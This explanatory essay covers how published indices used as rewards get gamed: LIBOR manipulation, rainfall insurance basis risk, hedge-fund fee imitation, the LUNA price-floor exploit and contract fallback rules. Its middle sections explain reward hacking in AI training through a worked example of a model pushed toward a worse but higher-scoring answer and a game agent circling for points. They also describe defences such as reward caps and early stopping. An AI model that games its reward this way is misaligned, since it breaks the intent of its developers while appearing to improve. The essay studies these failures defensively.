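# Published indices as reward and evaluation targets, and how they are gamed

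## The parts of a reward tied to a published index

An external index is a number that a third party computes by a stated method and publishes, and that others use as a reference. Examples include consumer price indices, stock indices, a weather station's seasonal rainfall total and an AI model's score on a public leaderboard. Many contracts base payments on such an index. For example, a loan's interest rate may follow a published market rate, a fund manager's fee may depend on beating a stock index, and an insurance policy may pay out when recorded rainfall falls below a set level.

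AI developers use outside numbers in similar ways. A developer can train a forecasting model with a reward that depends on a published market price. Leaderboards rank finished models by their results on public tests, and laboratories use those ranks to choose and advertise models. A safety policy can require stricter safeguards once a model passes a stated level on an outside measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

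Financial law has the most developed vocabulary for the parts of a reward tied to an index. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines an index as any published figure that someone regularly determines, by a formula or some other method, from prices, rates, surveys or other values. The index becomes a "benchmark" once a payment under a financial contract depends on it. (In AI, "benchmark" usually means a public set of test tasks.) The administrator is the person or body that controls how the index is produced, and a contributor supplies the data that go into it. The regulation counts only people and firms as contributors, but it makes sense to include a rain gauge or a voter on a chatbot leaderboard too.

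The regulation also exempts any index provider who does not know, and could not reasonably have known, that others use the index in this way. So an administrator can publish a number for one purpose without knowing that someone's pay depends on it. This is probably common in AI, where a researcher who builds a test set to compare models may never have planned for models to be trained to score well on it.

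### Why anyone pays by an outside number

Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, explain the attraction of a published benchmark with a forward contract for gold. The buyer agrees to pay the difference between a price fixed today and the market price on a later date. On that date, one party gains from a high measured price and the other from a low one, so without an independently announced price they could easily disagree about the sum due. They might choose to deliver physical gold, which costs more, or never sign the contract.

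A published price removes most of this trouble. Neither party computes it, both can look it up, and nobody has to set up a new measurement. It also helps a client check an agent's claims. In another of Duffie and Stein's examples, a broker tells a client that her euros sold for an excellent $1.3500 each. If a published rate from nearly the same moment is $1.3501, the client can see that the claim is fair.

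Tying a reward to a published index is much less reliable when the party being paid helps to set the index. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the reference rate for trillions of dollars of loans. It came from a daily poll in which large banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and some of those banks held trading positions whose value depended on the result. Duffie and Stein note that a trader with a large enough position could profit from a distortion of a hundredth of a percentage point. American and British regulators fined three banks a total of more than $2.6 billion between June 2012 and February 2013, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), the standards that IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, drew up in response.

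### From the world to the reward

Several steps connect the state of the world to the money, and each can fail in its own way. Rainfall insurance is a clear example. *Introduction to Weather Index Insurance* (2011) describes a simple drought policy that starts paying when rainfall over a stated period drops below 100 mm and pays the maximum at 50 mm. The optimiser is the person, firm or training process that gains from a higher reward, in this case the farmer.

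1. The world comes first: rain falls on a district, or fails to. Where the optimiser can act on the measured quantity itself, as a trader can on a price, it may move that quantity purely for the sake of the number.
2. Measurement follows, with a gauge at a weather station. Someone can falsify the reading, and ranchers in the United States have tampered with rain gauges to do so.
3. A formula combines the readings, here by adding them up over the season. If it rests on a few inputs, one false input can shift the result, which lowers the cost of manipulation (the least an optimiser must spend to move the index by a given amount).
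4. Publication makes the total available to both parties. The administrator may publish late, revise the figure afterwards or stop publishing.
5. The link rule converts the index into a payment, here through the 100 mm threshold and the 50 mm limit. A badly drawn rule can make a tiny movement of the index worth a fortune, or a large one worth nothing.
6. A fallback rule supplies a substitute when the index value is missing, late, revised or discontinued. If the substitute pays better than the true value would have, the optimiser gains from the gap in the record.
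7. The reward reaches the optimiser. From then on the optimiser has a reason to work for the payment, and to neglect whatever the index leaves out.

No single party is responsible for the whole chain. IOSCO holds the administrator responsible for collecting the data, applying the formula and distributing the result, even if other firms do the calculating and publishing. Whoever writes the contract is responsible for the link rule and the fallback rule. On those, IOSCO asks only that administrators encourage users to put robust fallback provisions in their contracts. An AI developer who turns a public score into a training reward is in the contract writer's position, deciding how the result of someone else's formula converts into reward.

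An invented contract gives steps 5 and 6 some numbers. An administrator publishes an index *I* once a month. The optimiser receives

reward = 10 × (*I* − 50), never below 0 or above 100.

The lower limit is the floor and the upper limit is the cap. If a month's value is missing, the parties use the last published value.

| Index *I* | 10 × (*I* − 50) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | −20 | 0 |
| 55 | 50 | 50 |
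| 63 | 130 | 100 |

Each point on the index between 50 and 60 adds 10 points of reward, and points outside that range add nothing. If the index is 55 in April and no value is published for May, the reward for May is still 50, regardless of what happened that month. The terms reflect the payer's aim only through the choice of *I*, so a poor choice can defeat the purpose of the contract even if every later step works perfectly.

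### Basis risk

Basis risk is the gap between what an index measures and what its user cares about. Insurers accept some of it to avoid moral hazard, the incentive to be careless about insured losses. Under ordinary crop insurance, an assessor visits the field and the insurer pays for the damage, so a farmer may be able to raise the claim by letting the damage get worse. A rainfall policy pays according to measured rain, so a farmer who neglects the field gets the same payout as a diligent neighbour but has less maize to sell. The insurer also saves the cost of sending out assessors.

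The trouble is that crops fail for reasons other than a dry weather station. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, separates four possible outcomes:

| | Index triggers a payment | Index triggers no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer loses the crop | The policy works as intended | The farmer loses both crop and premium |
| Farmer keeps the crop | The farmer receives a windfall | The farmer loses only the premium |

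The worst case is the top right cell, where insects, disease or a local dry spell destroy a whole crop while the station records good rain. The farmer then ends up poorer than if she had never bought the policy. Clarke concludes that a person who cares only about the worst case should buy no index insurance at any positive price, because buying it makes the worst case worse. With ordinary insurance, the same person would buy full cover. Field studies had found that the most cautious farmers bought the least rainfall insurance. Other economists had put this down to distrust or lack of cash, but on Clarke's account the farmers may have been right to buy so little.

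He tested the idea on maize policies that insurers sold in 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. For 1999 to 2007, he compared recorded harvests with the payments that the policies would have made, which gave him 261 pairs. The yield averaged 831 kg per hectare in the 13 worst harvests, against 5,381 kg in the best group. The policies would have paid nothing for five of those 13 harvests. The average payment across the 13 was 52.0% of the highest that each policy would have made over the period, compared with 29.7% across all harvests. The index therefore carried some information about crop failure, but farmers could hardly rely on it to pay when their crops failed.

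Clarke uses the ratio of those two averages to calculate a limit on the price. No risk-averse farmer with these prospects should buy any of a policy that costs more than about 1.75 times its expected payment. He cites estimates that unsubsidised policies in India cost between 1.75 and 5.26 times their expected payment. Thirteen harvests is a small sample, and Clarke had to pool districts to get even that many. However, his yields are averages over whole subdistricts, which smooth out losses on single farms, so the mismatch for an individual farmer was probably larger than in his figures.

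Basis risk exists even when nobody tries to exploit the index, and some protections against cheating increase it. Duffie and Stein describe this trade-off for financial benchmarks, where averaging over more transactions, a longer period and more kinds of trade makes the number harder to distort but may make it fit each user's needs less well.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim. Rainfall is a proxy for crop loss, and a test score is a proxy for usefulness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) formalizes the AI case. For an input *x* and a model's output *y*, developers want a high true reward *r*\*(*x*, *y*), which they cannot observe, so they train on a proxy reward *r̃*(*x*, *y*) made from human ratings, AI labels or checking programs. The proxy gap is the difference between the two rewards. A learned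 metric is a score that comes from a trained model, such as a reward model or an AI judge, rather than from a published calculation.

The proxy gap closely resembles basis risk. The large difference is that an optimiser may be able to influence its index, while a farmer insured against low rainfall cannot make it rain less. If the optimiser can influence the index, it will look for ways to raise it, and the easiest ways may not serve the aim. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

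*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows with a small calculation how this can happen to a proxy that looked sound. In the example, a model can give three answers to a question, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the scoring happens to favour.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
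|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks like a good guide because its correlation with true quality is about 0.88. The correlation is this high because the model rarely gives answer C. But C has the highest reward, so training that optimizes the reward strongly enough will make the model give C every time. A developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement as its average rises from 0.55 to 0.64, while average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

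That is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving the intended aim, or while harming it. The survey follows the formal definition of Skalse and colleagues, who reserve the term for cases where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) retells a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An AI agent earned points for hitting checkpoints along the course, and it learned to circle endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

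*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained on legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. A value near 1 indicates a healthy proxy, and a drift towards zero or below indicates that the model is exploiting it. This check requires a measurement of the true reward, and developers usually choose a proxy because they don't have one.

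An optimiser can open a gap between an index and its aim without intending to. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which divides Goodhart's law into four variants. In the regressional variant, choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck, as when a laboratory picks the best of fifty similar models on a noisy test. In the extremal variant, a relation between index and aim that held for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. In the causal variant, raising the index does nothing for the aim, because some third factor had been moving both. Only the adversarial variant involves someone deliberately seeking out a gap between the two.

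Theorists disagree somewhat about how bad this must get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that if a proxy omits something that matters, hard enough optimisation will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the score, and that nobody can tell in advance where this begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for very capable agents, which do so much damage in pursuit of a simple proxy that acting without the proxy would have been better. It also proves a more positive result, "Goldilocks' law", which says that under certain conditions even a proxy that conveys very little about the true aim can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

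Both works concern idealised agents, so a developer can't use either to predict when a particular index will fail. But the rainfall policy fits the milder result, because although its basis risk is serious, a farmer who leaves the gauge alone can't increase it. The same index would be a much worse target for an optimiser that could tamper with the gauge, the formula or the fallback rule.

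## Thresholds, caps and floors in the reward rule

Even an unmanipulated index can lead to bad behaviour if the link rule rewards the wrong movements in it. Most link rules reward the level of an index, its change, performance relative to it, or the crossing of a threshold.

| The rule pays for | Example | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Level | $1 a month for each index point | Pushing the index up by any means, or taking over one that is already high |
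| Change | $1 for each point gained since last month | Lowering the starting value first |
| Relative performance | 20% of a fund's return above a stock index | Choosing an index that is easy to beat, or taking risks that the index leaves out |
| Threshold | $100 if the index reaches 60 | Gambling or shifting results between periods to get over the line |

A rule that pays for changes in an index must also specify what happens when the index falls. Suppose the rule pays $1 for each point gained, and an index starts at 50 and then reads 60, 50 and 60 over the next three months. If the rule also deducts $1 for each point lost, the optimiser receives $10 in total, the same as for a single rise from 50 to 60. If the rule ignores falls, the optimiser receives $20 and could keep collecting $10 for every dip and recovery. Hedge funds often prevent this with a high-water mark, under which the manager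 earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous best.

Measuring performance relative to an index removes the luck that everyone shares. A fund manager shouldn't get a bonus merely because the whole market rose. But the reward depends only on the difference between two returns, and a manager can often produce a difference without skill.

### Gambling near a floor or a cap

The example contract in the previous section paid 10 × (*I* − 50), with a floor of 0 and a cap of 100. Suppose the optimiser can make the index more variable without changing its average.

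| Safe index | Safe reward | Gamble with the same average index | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Even chance of 40 or 60 | 50 |
| 58 | 80 | Even chance of 48 or 68 | 50 |
| 58 | 80 | 58 chances in 60 of reaching 60, otherwise 0 | 96.7 |

At 50 the optimiser can gamble without losing any reward, because the floor makes the reward at 40 the same as at 50. At 58 the even gamble is a bad one, because the cap removes any reward for going beyond 60, while a drop to 48 loses the full 80. Once the index is safely at 60, a higher index earns no more reward, so the optimiser has no reason to gamble or to improve further.

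The last row shows that a cap doesn't fix the problem that a floor creates. The optimiser selects an almost certain gain of two index points despite a small chance of total collapse, because the floor gives an index of 0 the same reward as an index of 50.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, work out what this means for contracts in general. In their model, an agent chooses how hard to work and sees roughly how the work has turned out. He can then add any random noise to the result, at no cost, as long as the noise averages zero. If the contract gives him utility *v*(*y*) for a final result *y*, the most he can get on average from an interim result *x* is

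*v*ᶜ(*x*) = the largest value of (1 − *p*)·*v*(*w*) + *p*·*v*(*z*), where (1 − *p*)·*w* + *p*·*z* = *x*.

Here *w* and *z* are the two outcomes of the gamble and *p* is the probability of *z*. Economists call *v*ᶜ the concave closure of *v*. On a graph, it follows the line of a string stretched over the top of the payment curve. If the index in the example contract can fall as low as 0, *v*ᶜ rises in a straight line from a reward of 0 at *I* = 0 to a reward of 100 at *I* = 60, and is flat from there. At a safe index of 50, *v*ᶜ is 83.3, above the 50 that the even gamble earned.

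Wherever the contract lies below the string, the agent will gamble his way up to it. The payer therefore loses nothing by offering the string itself as the contract, which removes the agent's reason to gamble. If either party dislikes risk, the payer does strictly better this way. The "no-gaming constraint" of Barron and colleagues requires the agent's utility to be concave in output, meaning that each extra unit of output adds no more utility than the one before.

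They prove that a straight-line contract is optimal when the agent cares only about his average pay and the payer can't fine him beyond a fixed limit. If the agent couldn't gamble, the payer would prefer to concentrate the pay on the very best results, because that motivates effort cheaply. The need to prevent gambling rules that out. A contract that flattens towards the top would also prevent gambling, but a straight line motivates the agent better and leaves the payer with less risk.

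The straight line is expensive, though, because it has to start rising from the worst possible result and so rewards mediocre ones. In the example, each extra point below 60 would earn about 1.7, instead of the 10 that the original rule paid between 50 and 60. Barron and colleagues find that the cost of motivating a given effort grows without limit as the worst possible outcome gets worse, until effort is hardly worth paying for.

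All of this assumes that gambling carries no penalty for the agent. If the penalty grows with the noise, the best contract can curve upwards a little, as long as the curve isn't steep enough to make gambling worthwhile. Agents who dislike risk also need less restraint. An AI training algorithm that maximises average reward has no built-in dislike of risk, so the agent who cares only about averages is probably the closest match.

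### Quotas and the timing of sales

An optimiser who can't gamble may still be able to move results from one period to another. Under the example contract, two months at 50 earn nothing, but moving ten points from the second month to the first makes them 60 and 40, which earns 100. A cap encourages evening results out instead. Months at 65 and 55 earn 150, but moving five points from the first to the second makes both 60, which earns 200. Barron and colleagues prove that choosing when output counts is mathematically equivalent to gambling with it, and a straight-line contract again removes the incentive.

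Sales staff have plenty of opportunities to do this. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, studied manufacturing firms' sales. Because the firms' financial years end in different months, he could separate the year-end effect from seasonal demand. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year and lower at the start of the next, as you would expect if staff were rushing deals through to meet annual targets. However, company-wide figures can't show what any individual salesperson did.

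Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, examined individual deals at a leading seller of business software. The commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, so salespeople earned more by concentrating sales in one quarter than by spreading them over two. They agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The resulting mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue, on top of the extra commissions it paid.

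Managers also game thresholds through decisions about their subordinates. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used sales-pay records from 244 firms to study managers who were close to their own quotas. Such managers have a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's targets, even when the firm would do better to replace them. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of the retentions and quota adjustments among poor performers.

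Setting thresholds more often doesn't solve the problem. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* reports a field experiment in which daily quotas stopped weak salespeople from giving up towards the end of the month, as they had under monthly quotas. But strong salespeople gave up more often early in the month. Because a day is too short to earn credit for a difficult sale, staff also concentrated on cheap items. Fewer customers returned goods as a result, but sales of high-margin products fell, and so did profits.

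### Imitating skill with rare disasters

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that a fund manager with no skill can beat a market index for years by selling insurance against rare disasters, even though she doesn't control the index. Hedge funds usually charge 1% to 2% of assets each year, plus a bonus that is most often 20% of any return above a benchmark. The bonus has a floor at zero, and many funds don't disclose how they invest.

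Suppose that a manager has $100 million and wants to beat her benchmark by 10% this year. Leaving aside the benchmark's own return, she can do the following:

1. She sells options that will pay their buyers $110 million in total if the stock market falls below a chosen level before a set date. She picks the level so that buyers will pay $10 million for them.
2. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to cover the payout.
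3. If the market stays above the level, the options expire and the fund has beaten its benchmark by 10%. If it doesn't, the buyers take everything.

Given how markets price such options, the chance of losing everything is at most 1 in 11. At exactly those odds, the fund is worth $100 million on average, so the manager has added nothing. Yet in at least 10 years out of 11, her investors see a return 10% above the benchmark. Foster and Young prove that a manager can imitate any series of yearly excess returns this way, however the skilled manager earns them. If *x*₁, ..., *x*ₜ are the yearly multiples (1.10 for a 10% gain), the chance of matching every year's return is at least 1/(*x*₁ × ... × *x*ₜ). For ten years at 10%, that is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 38.6%.

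With a fee of 2% plus a 20% bonus and a safe return of 5%, the imitator can expect to earn over $40 million in ten years from a fund that starts at $100 million. A manager who really produced the extra 10% every year would earn over $80 million. A cautious imitator could run several funds with independent gambles, which would make her total income fairly predictable even though some of the funds would go bust.

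Foster and Young test the usual remedies. A high-water mark doesn't help, because the imitator can keep the money in safe bonds and report a new high every year until the crash. Delaying the bonus for ten years lowers the chance that she collects it, but the faked growth makes the bonus larger by the same proportion. In their example, the delayed bonus is $43.3 million if the fund survives. The chance of survival is 38.6%, so the bonus is worth about $16.7 million on average, or about $10 million after discounting for the wait, on top of the yearly 2% fees. (The paper presents $43.3 million as the average, but its formula leaves out the chance of a crash.) Making her invest in the fund also fails, because she can offset her stake with trades elsewhere. Even if she can't, the stake doesn't change the ratio between her expected wealth and a skilled manager's.

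Penalties remove the floor, but any penalty large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers, because managers must set money aside to cover it. Suppose that each manager deposits $1 and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could instead have invested that dollar herself and turned it into $2.59 over ten years, on top of the safe return, so she will run the fund only if her fee is more than $1.59. The imitator has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit. He profits on average if 0.386 × the fee is more than $0.614, which also means a fee above $1.59.

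This result applies when investors try to tell managers apart by their returns alone. In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the article that grew out of the paper, Foster and Young conclude that delayed bonuses and clawbacks won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. An investor who can see the options can recognize the risk before a crash.

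Removing the floor can still improve the decisions of managers who do have useful information. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, model a fee that falls when the fund lags its benchmark by as much as it rises when the fund beats it. They find that, with a suitable benchmark, such a fee can steer the fund towards the risk investors want and capture nearly all the value of the manager's information. Their model assumes an informed manager, so investors would still need to find one.

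### A performance measure that punishes hidden risk

Many investors rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes several ways to inflate it. A manager can spread losses over several reports so that returns look steadier. After a lucky start, she can move everything into safe assets to keep the ratio high for the rest of the period. She can also sell options against rare events, which raises the average return while adding a risk that rarely shows up in the standard deviation.

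Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, set out the conditions under which a measure can resist such tricks. A manager without information shouldn't be able to expect a higher score by departing from the benchmark, while one with real information should. Their measure is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δ*t*) × ln[(1/*T*) × Σ((1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *f*ₜ))^(1 − ρ)],

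where the sum runs over *T* periods, each lasting Δ*t* years. In period *t*, *r*ₜ is the fund's return and *f*ₜ is the safe return. The number ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises risk, and users commonly choose a value between 2 and 4. The result is a yearly rate. A fund with Θ = 3% is as good, for an investor with that attitude to risk, as a safe asset paying three percentage points more than the usual safe rate.

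The measure rises with returns, but each gain adds less than an equal loss takes away. It also treats every period separately, so a manager can't improve her expected score by changing her level of risk after a lucky start. With ρ = 3 and yearly returns, a fund that beats the safe return by 10% for ten years scores 9.5%. A fund that does so for nine years and then falls 90% short in the tenth has an average excess return of zero, but it scores about −119%. A total loss would make the score minus infinity.

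These scores penalize an imitator only once the disaster appears in the record. Until then, the imitator scores the same 9.5% as a skilled manager. The protection applies to the average over all the histories that might have happened, but an investor sees only one of them. It would also disappear if someone used the score to set a bonus that couldn't go below zero, because the bonus would bring back the floor. A score can fall without limit but a manager's pay can't, which helps explain why Foster and Young could prove that every pay scheme is open to gaming while accepting that some performance measures aren't.

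The measure also deducts little for milder risks. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculated the deduction for returns with a long tail of losses. With ρ = 3 and monthly returns that have a standard deviation of 6%, the ordinary deduction for risk is about 0.54 percentage points a month. Making returns noticeably lopsided towards losses (one unit of negative skewness) raises it by only about 3%, or less than 0.02 percentage points. The penalty grows considerably when volatility or ρ is higher.

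The measure also depends on honest reporting. Under its formula, spreading out reported losses can raise the score, although Rácz writes that it can't. Suppose a fund beats the safe return by 20% one year and falls 20% short the next. With ρ = 3, it scores −6.0%. If the manager reports the same total result as two equal years, the score rises to −2.0%. Rácz describes a check for this, the "doubt ratio" of Brown and colleagues, which estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to find the fund unattractive. A very high ratio suggests that the returns are too smooth to be genuine. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had extreme ratios, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those.

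### Caps on rewards in AI training

In AI training, a cap can protect against rare answers whose rewards are far too high. Developers often discourage a model from drifting far from its original behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but their probability falls only slowly as their size increases.

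Suppose the original model makes an error of 1,000 once in a million answers, and an error of 1,000,000 once in a trillion.

| Error in the reward | Original frequency | Frequency after training | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

The more extreme answer gives a hundred times the gain with a quarter of the divergence. By going further into the tail, training can raise the average reward without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so the model behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful. This doesn't work with a light tail. If an error of size *E* has a probability of about e^(−*E*), making the first answer appear once in 100 times requires a divergence of about 10, which is as large as the gain.

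A cap on the reward removes the unlimited gain. If rewards can only lie between 0 and 10, an answer that appears once in 100 times can add at most 0.1 to the average, however large its original error. Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, trained to predict human ratings, and their results were consistent with light tails. They had found a way for training to fail, but no evidence that it was already happening in those models. An index built from prices or money amounts could be more dangerous, because these often have heavy tails.

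*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) tested a bounded reward on language models. The reward is the difference between the reward model's scores for an answer and for a reference answer, passed through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1. It rises quickly for an answer slightly better than the reference, but extreme scores add almost nothing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test in which an AI judge compares answers, the resulting models won at least 5 percentage points more often than those trained with competing methods. They also still performed well after two full passes through the training data. Because an AI judge picked the winners, part of the improvement could reflect the judge's preferences.

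A cap limits the damage from one answer but not how often a model repeats a trick. In the three-answer example in the previous section, every reward was between 0 and 1, and training still settled on the worst answer because it had the highest score. Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness, because a wrong answer that passes earns the full reward, and a model that learns to produce one can do so every time. The developer also has to avoid setting the cap too low, because a model gains nothing from improving once its answers reach the maximum.

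### Stopping before the reward goes wrong

Another defence is to stop training early, while the index and the aim are still rising together. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a stopping point exists in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended in the other to make ten proxies increasingly distant from the true reward. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

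Their explanation is geometric. Each possible way of behaving is a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. These points fill a shape with flat walls, and each reward function is a direction across it. Training moves the agent in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both improve until the agent reaches a wall. The agent then has to slide along the wall, which may lower the true reward. Each further wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward is more likely to fall the longer training continues.

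This gives a rule for when to stop training. If a developer knows that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, the true reward must keep rising as long as the path is within 60 degrees of the proxy. Beyond that, it might fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that early stopping based on this geometry can prevent any fall, but training may end while the true reward could still have risen. The method also requires a known limit on how wrong the proxy is, which a developer rarely has for a large language model. The moving correlation used in *Better Call Reward* could be a more practical warning, but only where someone can measure the true reward during training.

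### A floor inside the index

Sometimes the index has its own floor, and the people who use it may not know. LUNA was a cryptocurrency that lost almost all its value in May 2022. Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to automated financial programs, published a LUNA price with a built-in minimum of $0.10. Two lending services, Venus and Blizz Finance, used Chainlink's price to decide how much customers could borrow against their coins. As LUNA sank towards one cent, the published price stuck at about $0.107. (The price had also gone stale, which is a matter for the fallback rule.)

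Anyone could now buy LUNA at the market price and use it as collateral valued at roughly ten times as much. Suppose a service lends up to half the value of the collateral. A borrower spends $1,000 on 100,000 coins at one cent each. The service values them at $10,700 and lends $5,350 in other currencies. The borrower keeps the loan, for a profit of $4,350, and the service is left with coins worth $1,000 or less.

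Press reports at the time put the losses at roughly $11 million for Venus and $8 million for Blizz. The borrowers spent nothing on manipulation because they never had to falsify a price or move the market. Minimum and maximum values can protect users from a large error in the data, but they make the published value wrong when the true value moves outside them. A lender can guard against this by looking up the index's limits in advance, comparing the published price with a second source, and refusing new loans when the price gets close to a limit.

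## Fallback rules for a missing, stale or withdrawn index

The services that lent against LUNA lost money partly because its published price had stopped updating and their programs kept treating it as current. An index can fail its users in four ways, and each raises a different question for the contract writer.

| Event | Example | What the contract must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Value missing | The administrator publishes nothing for a day | Whether to skip the day or fill the gap |
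| Value late | A price feed keeps showing an old price | How old a value may be before the parties stop using it |
| Value revised | A statistics office corrects last month's figure | Which edition counts |
| Index changed or ended | The administrator adopts a new formula or closes | What replaces the index, and how to adjust for the difference |

Contract writers usually have the parties reuse the last value, switch to a substitute index with an adjustment, work down an ordered list of sources, let a named person decide, or pay nothing.

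Reusing the last value is fine for a short gap. *Frequently Asked Questions IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments* (2025), from the derivatives trade body ISDA, describes two such gaps in SOFR, a published measure of the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. On Good Friday in both 2021 and 2023, the official calendar showed a working day but no SOFR value appeared. Bloomberg, which computes rates from SOFR for ISDA, treated the day as a holiday. A rate that compounds daily then uses the previous day's value for the gap, and one reused value in ninety days hardly changes the total.

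Revisions are harder to handle. Suppose the example contract pays 50 for an index of 55, and the administrator later corrects the index to 59, which would have earned 90. If the first published value is final, a false value only has to go uncorrected until the payment date. If the contract waits for the corrected value, everyone is paid later. The worst rule would let the optimiser claim the extra 40 after an upward revision but keep any overpayment after a downward one, because it could then gain from errors without ever losing from them.

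### What a missing value is worth

The example contract, which pays 10 for each index point between 50 and 60, fills a missing month with the last published value. Suppose the index stood at 58 in April and everyone expects 52 in May. If the administrator publishes that figure, the optimiser gets 20. If nothing is published, the optimiser gets 80. The optimiser could therefore profitably spend up to 60 to prevent publication. A contributor might be able to prevent it at no cost by not sending in its data.

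| Fallback rule | Reward for May | Gain over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Last value, 58 | 80 | 60 |
| Substitute index at 49, plus its usual gap of 3 | 20 | 0 |
| No payment | 0 | −20 |
| An expert picks a value between 50 and 58 | 0 to 80 | −20 to 60 |

The paid party should therefore expect no gain from triggering the fallback. Paying nothing meets this rule, but the payer then saves 20 whenever publication fails. That is a problem between two banks that both contribute to the index. It matters much less in AI training, where the developer has little reason to withhold a reward from its own model.

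A fallback reward that is fair on average can still give an optimiser a reason to block the index. Suppose May's index is equally likely to be 52, which earns a reward of 20, or 64, which earns 100. A flat fallback reward of 60 matches the average. But an optimiser who learns the figure shortly before publication will block it only when it is 52, and so receive 60 or 100, an average of 80. The fallback must therefore offer no gain given what the optimiser knows while it can still act. A substitute index helps because it carries fresh information about the same month. The other solution is to prevent the optimiser from triggering the fallback.

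### The end of LIBOR

The end of LIBOR tested fallback rules on a huge scale. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks largely stopped borrowing from each other in the way LIBOR measured (Federal Reserve, Federal Register, 2023). The contributing banks had few real transactions to base their estimates on, and scandals over false submissions had also damaged trust in the rate. In 2021 LIBOR's British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced that the banks' contributions to the main dollar rates would end after 30 June 2023.

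The *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) from ARRC, a committee of private firms convened by the Federal Reserve, put dollar LIBOR exposures at about $223 trillion at the end of 2020. About $74 trillion of that would still be outstanding after June 2023. Most of that $74 trillion was in derivatives, whose users could adopt a common fallback by signing a single ISDA protocol. The remaining $5 trillion or so was in loans, bonds and similar products with varied fallback rules, and often the only way to find out what a contract required was for someone to read it.

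Under the terms of many bonds, issuers had to poll banks for a rate if LIBOR was missing and, if that failed, use the last published LIBOR. This was presumably meant for an outage of a day or two. Once LIBOR ended permanently, the polls would have failed too, and Mondaq's *Federal LIBOR Legislation Signed Into Law* points out that floating-rate notes would then have become fixed-rate until they matured.

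Suppose a company owes $1 million on a note that pays LIBOR plus 1%, and when LIBOR ends, the note keeps using its last value, 5.5%. The company would pay 6.5%, or $65,000 a year, for the rest of the note's life. If market rates later fell to 2%, a floating note would cost only $30,000 a year, so the company would be overpaying by $35,000. If LIBOR had instead ended while rates were near zero, and rates had then risen, the investors would have lost. Who gained would depend on when LIBOR happened to end, even though both sides had agreed to payments that followed the market.

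The parties also could not easily rewrite the bonds. US law typically requires every holder to consent to a change in a bond's interest rate, and an investor who stood to gain from the frozen rate had no reason to agree.

#### A new rate plus a spread

ISDA's fallback replaces LIBOR with SOFR and makes two adjustments. The first is for time. Three-month LIBOR was a single rate for a three-month loan, while SOFR changes every day, so the calculation compounds the daily rates over the same period:

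compounded rate = (360/*D*) × [(1 + *r*₁*d*₁/360) × ... × (1 + *r*ₙ*d*ₙ/360) − 1].

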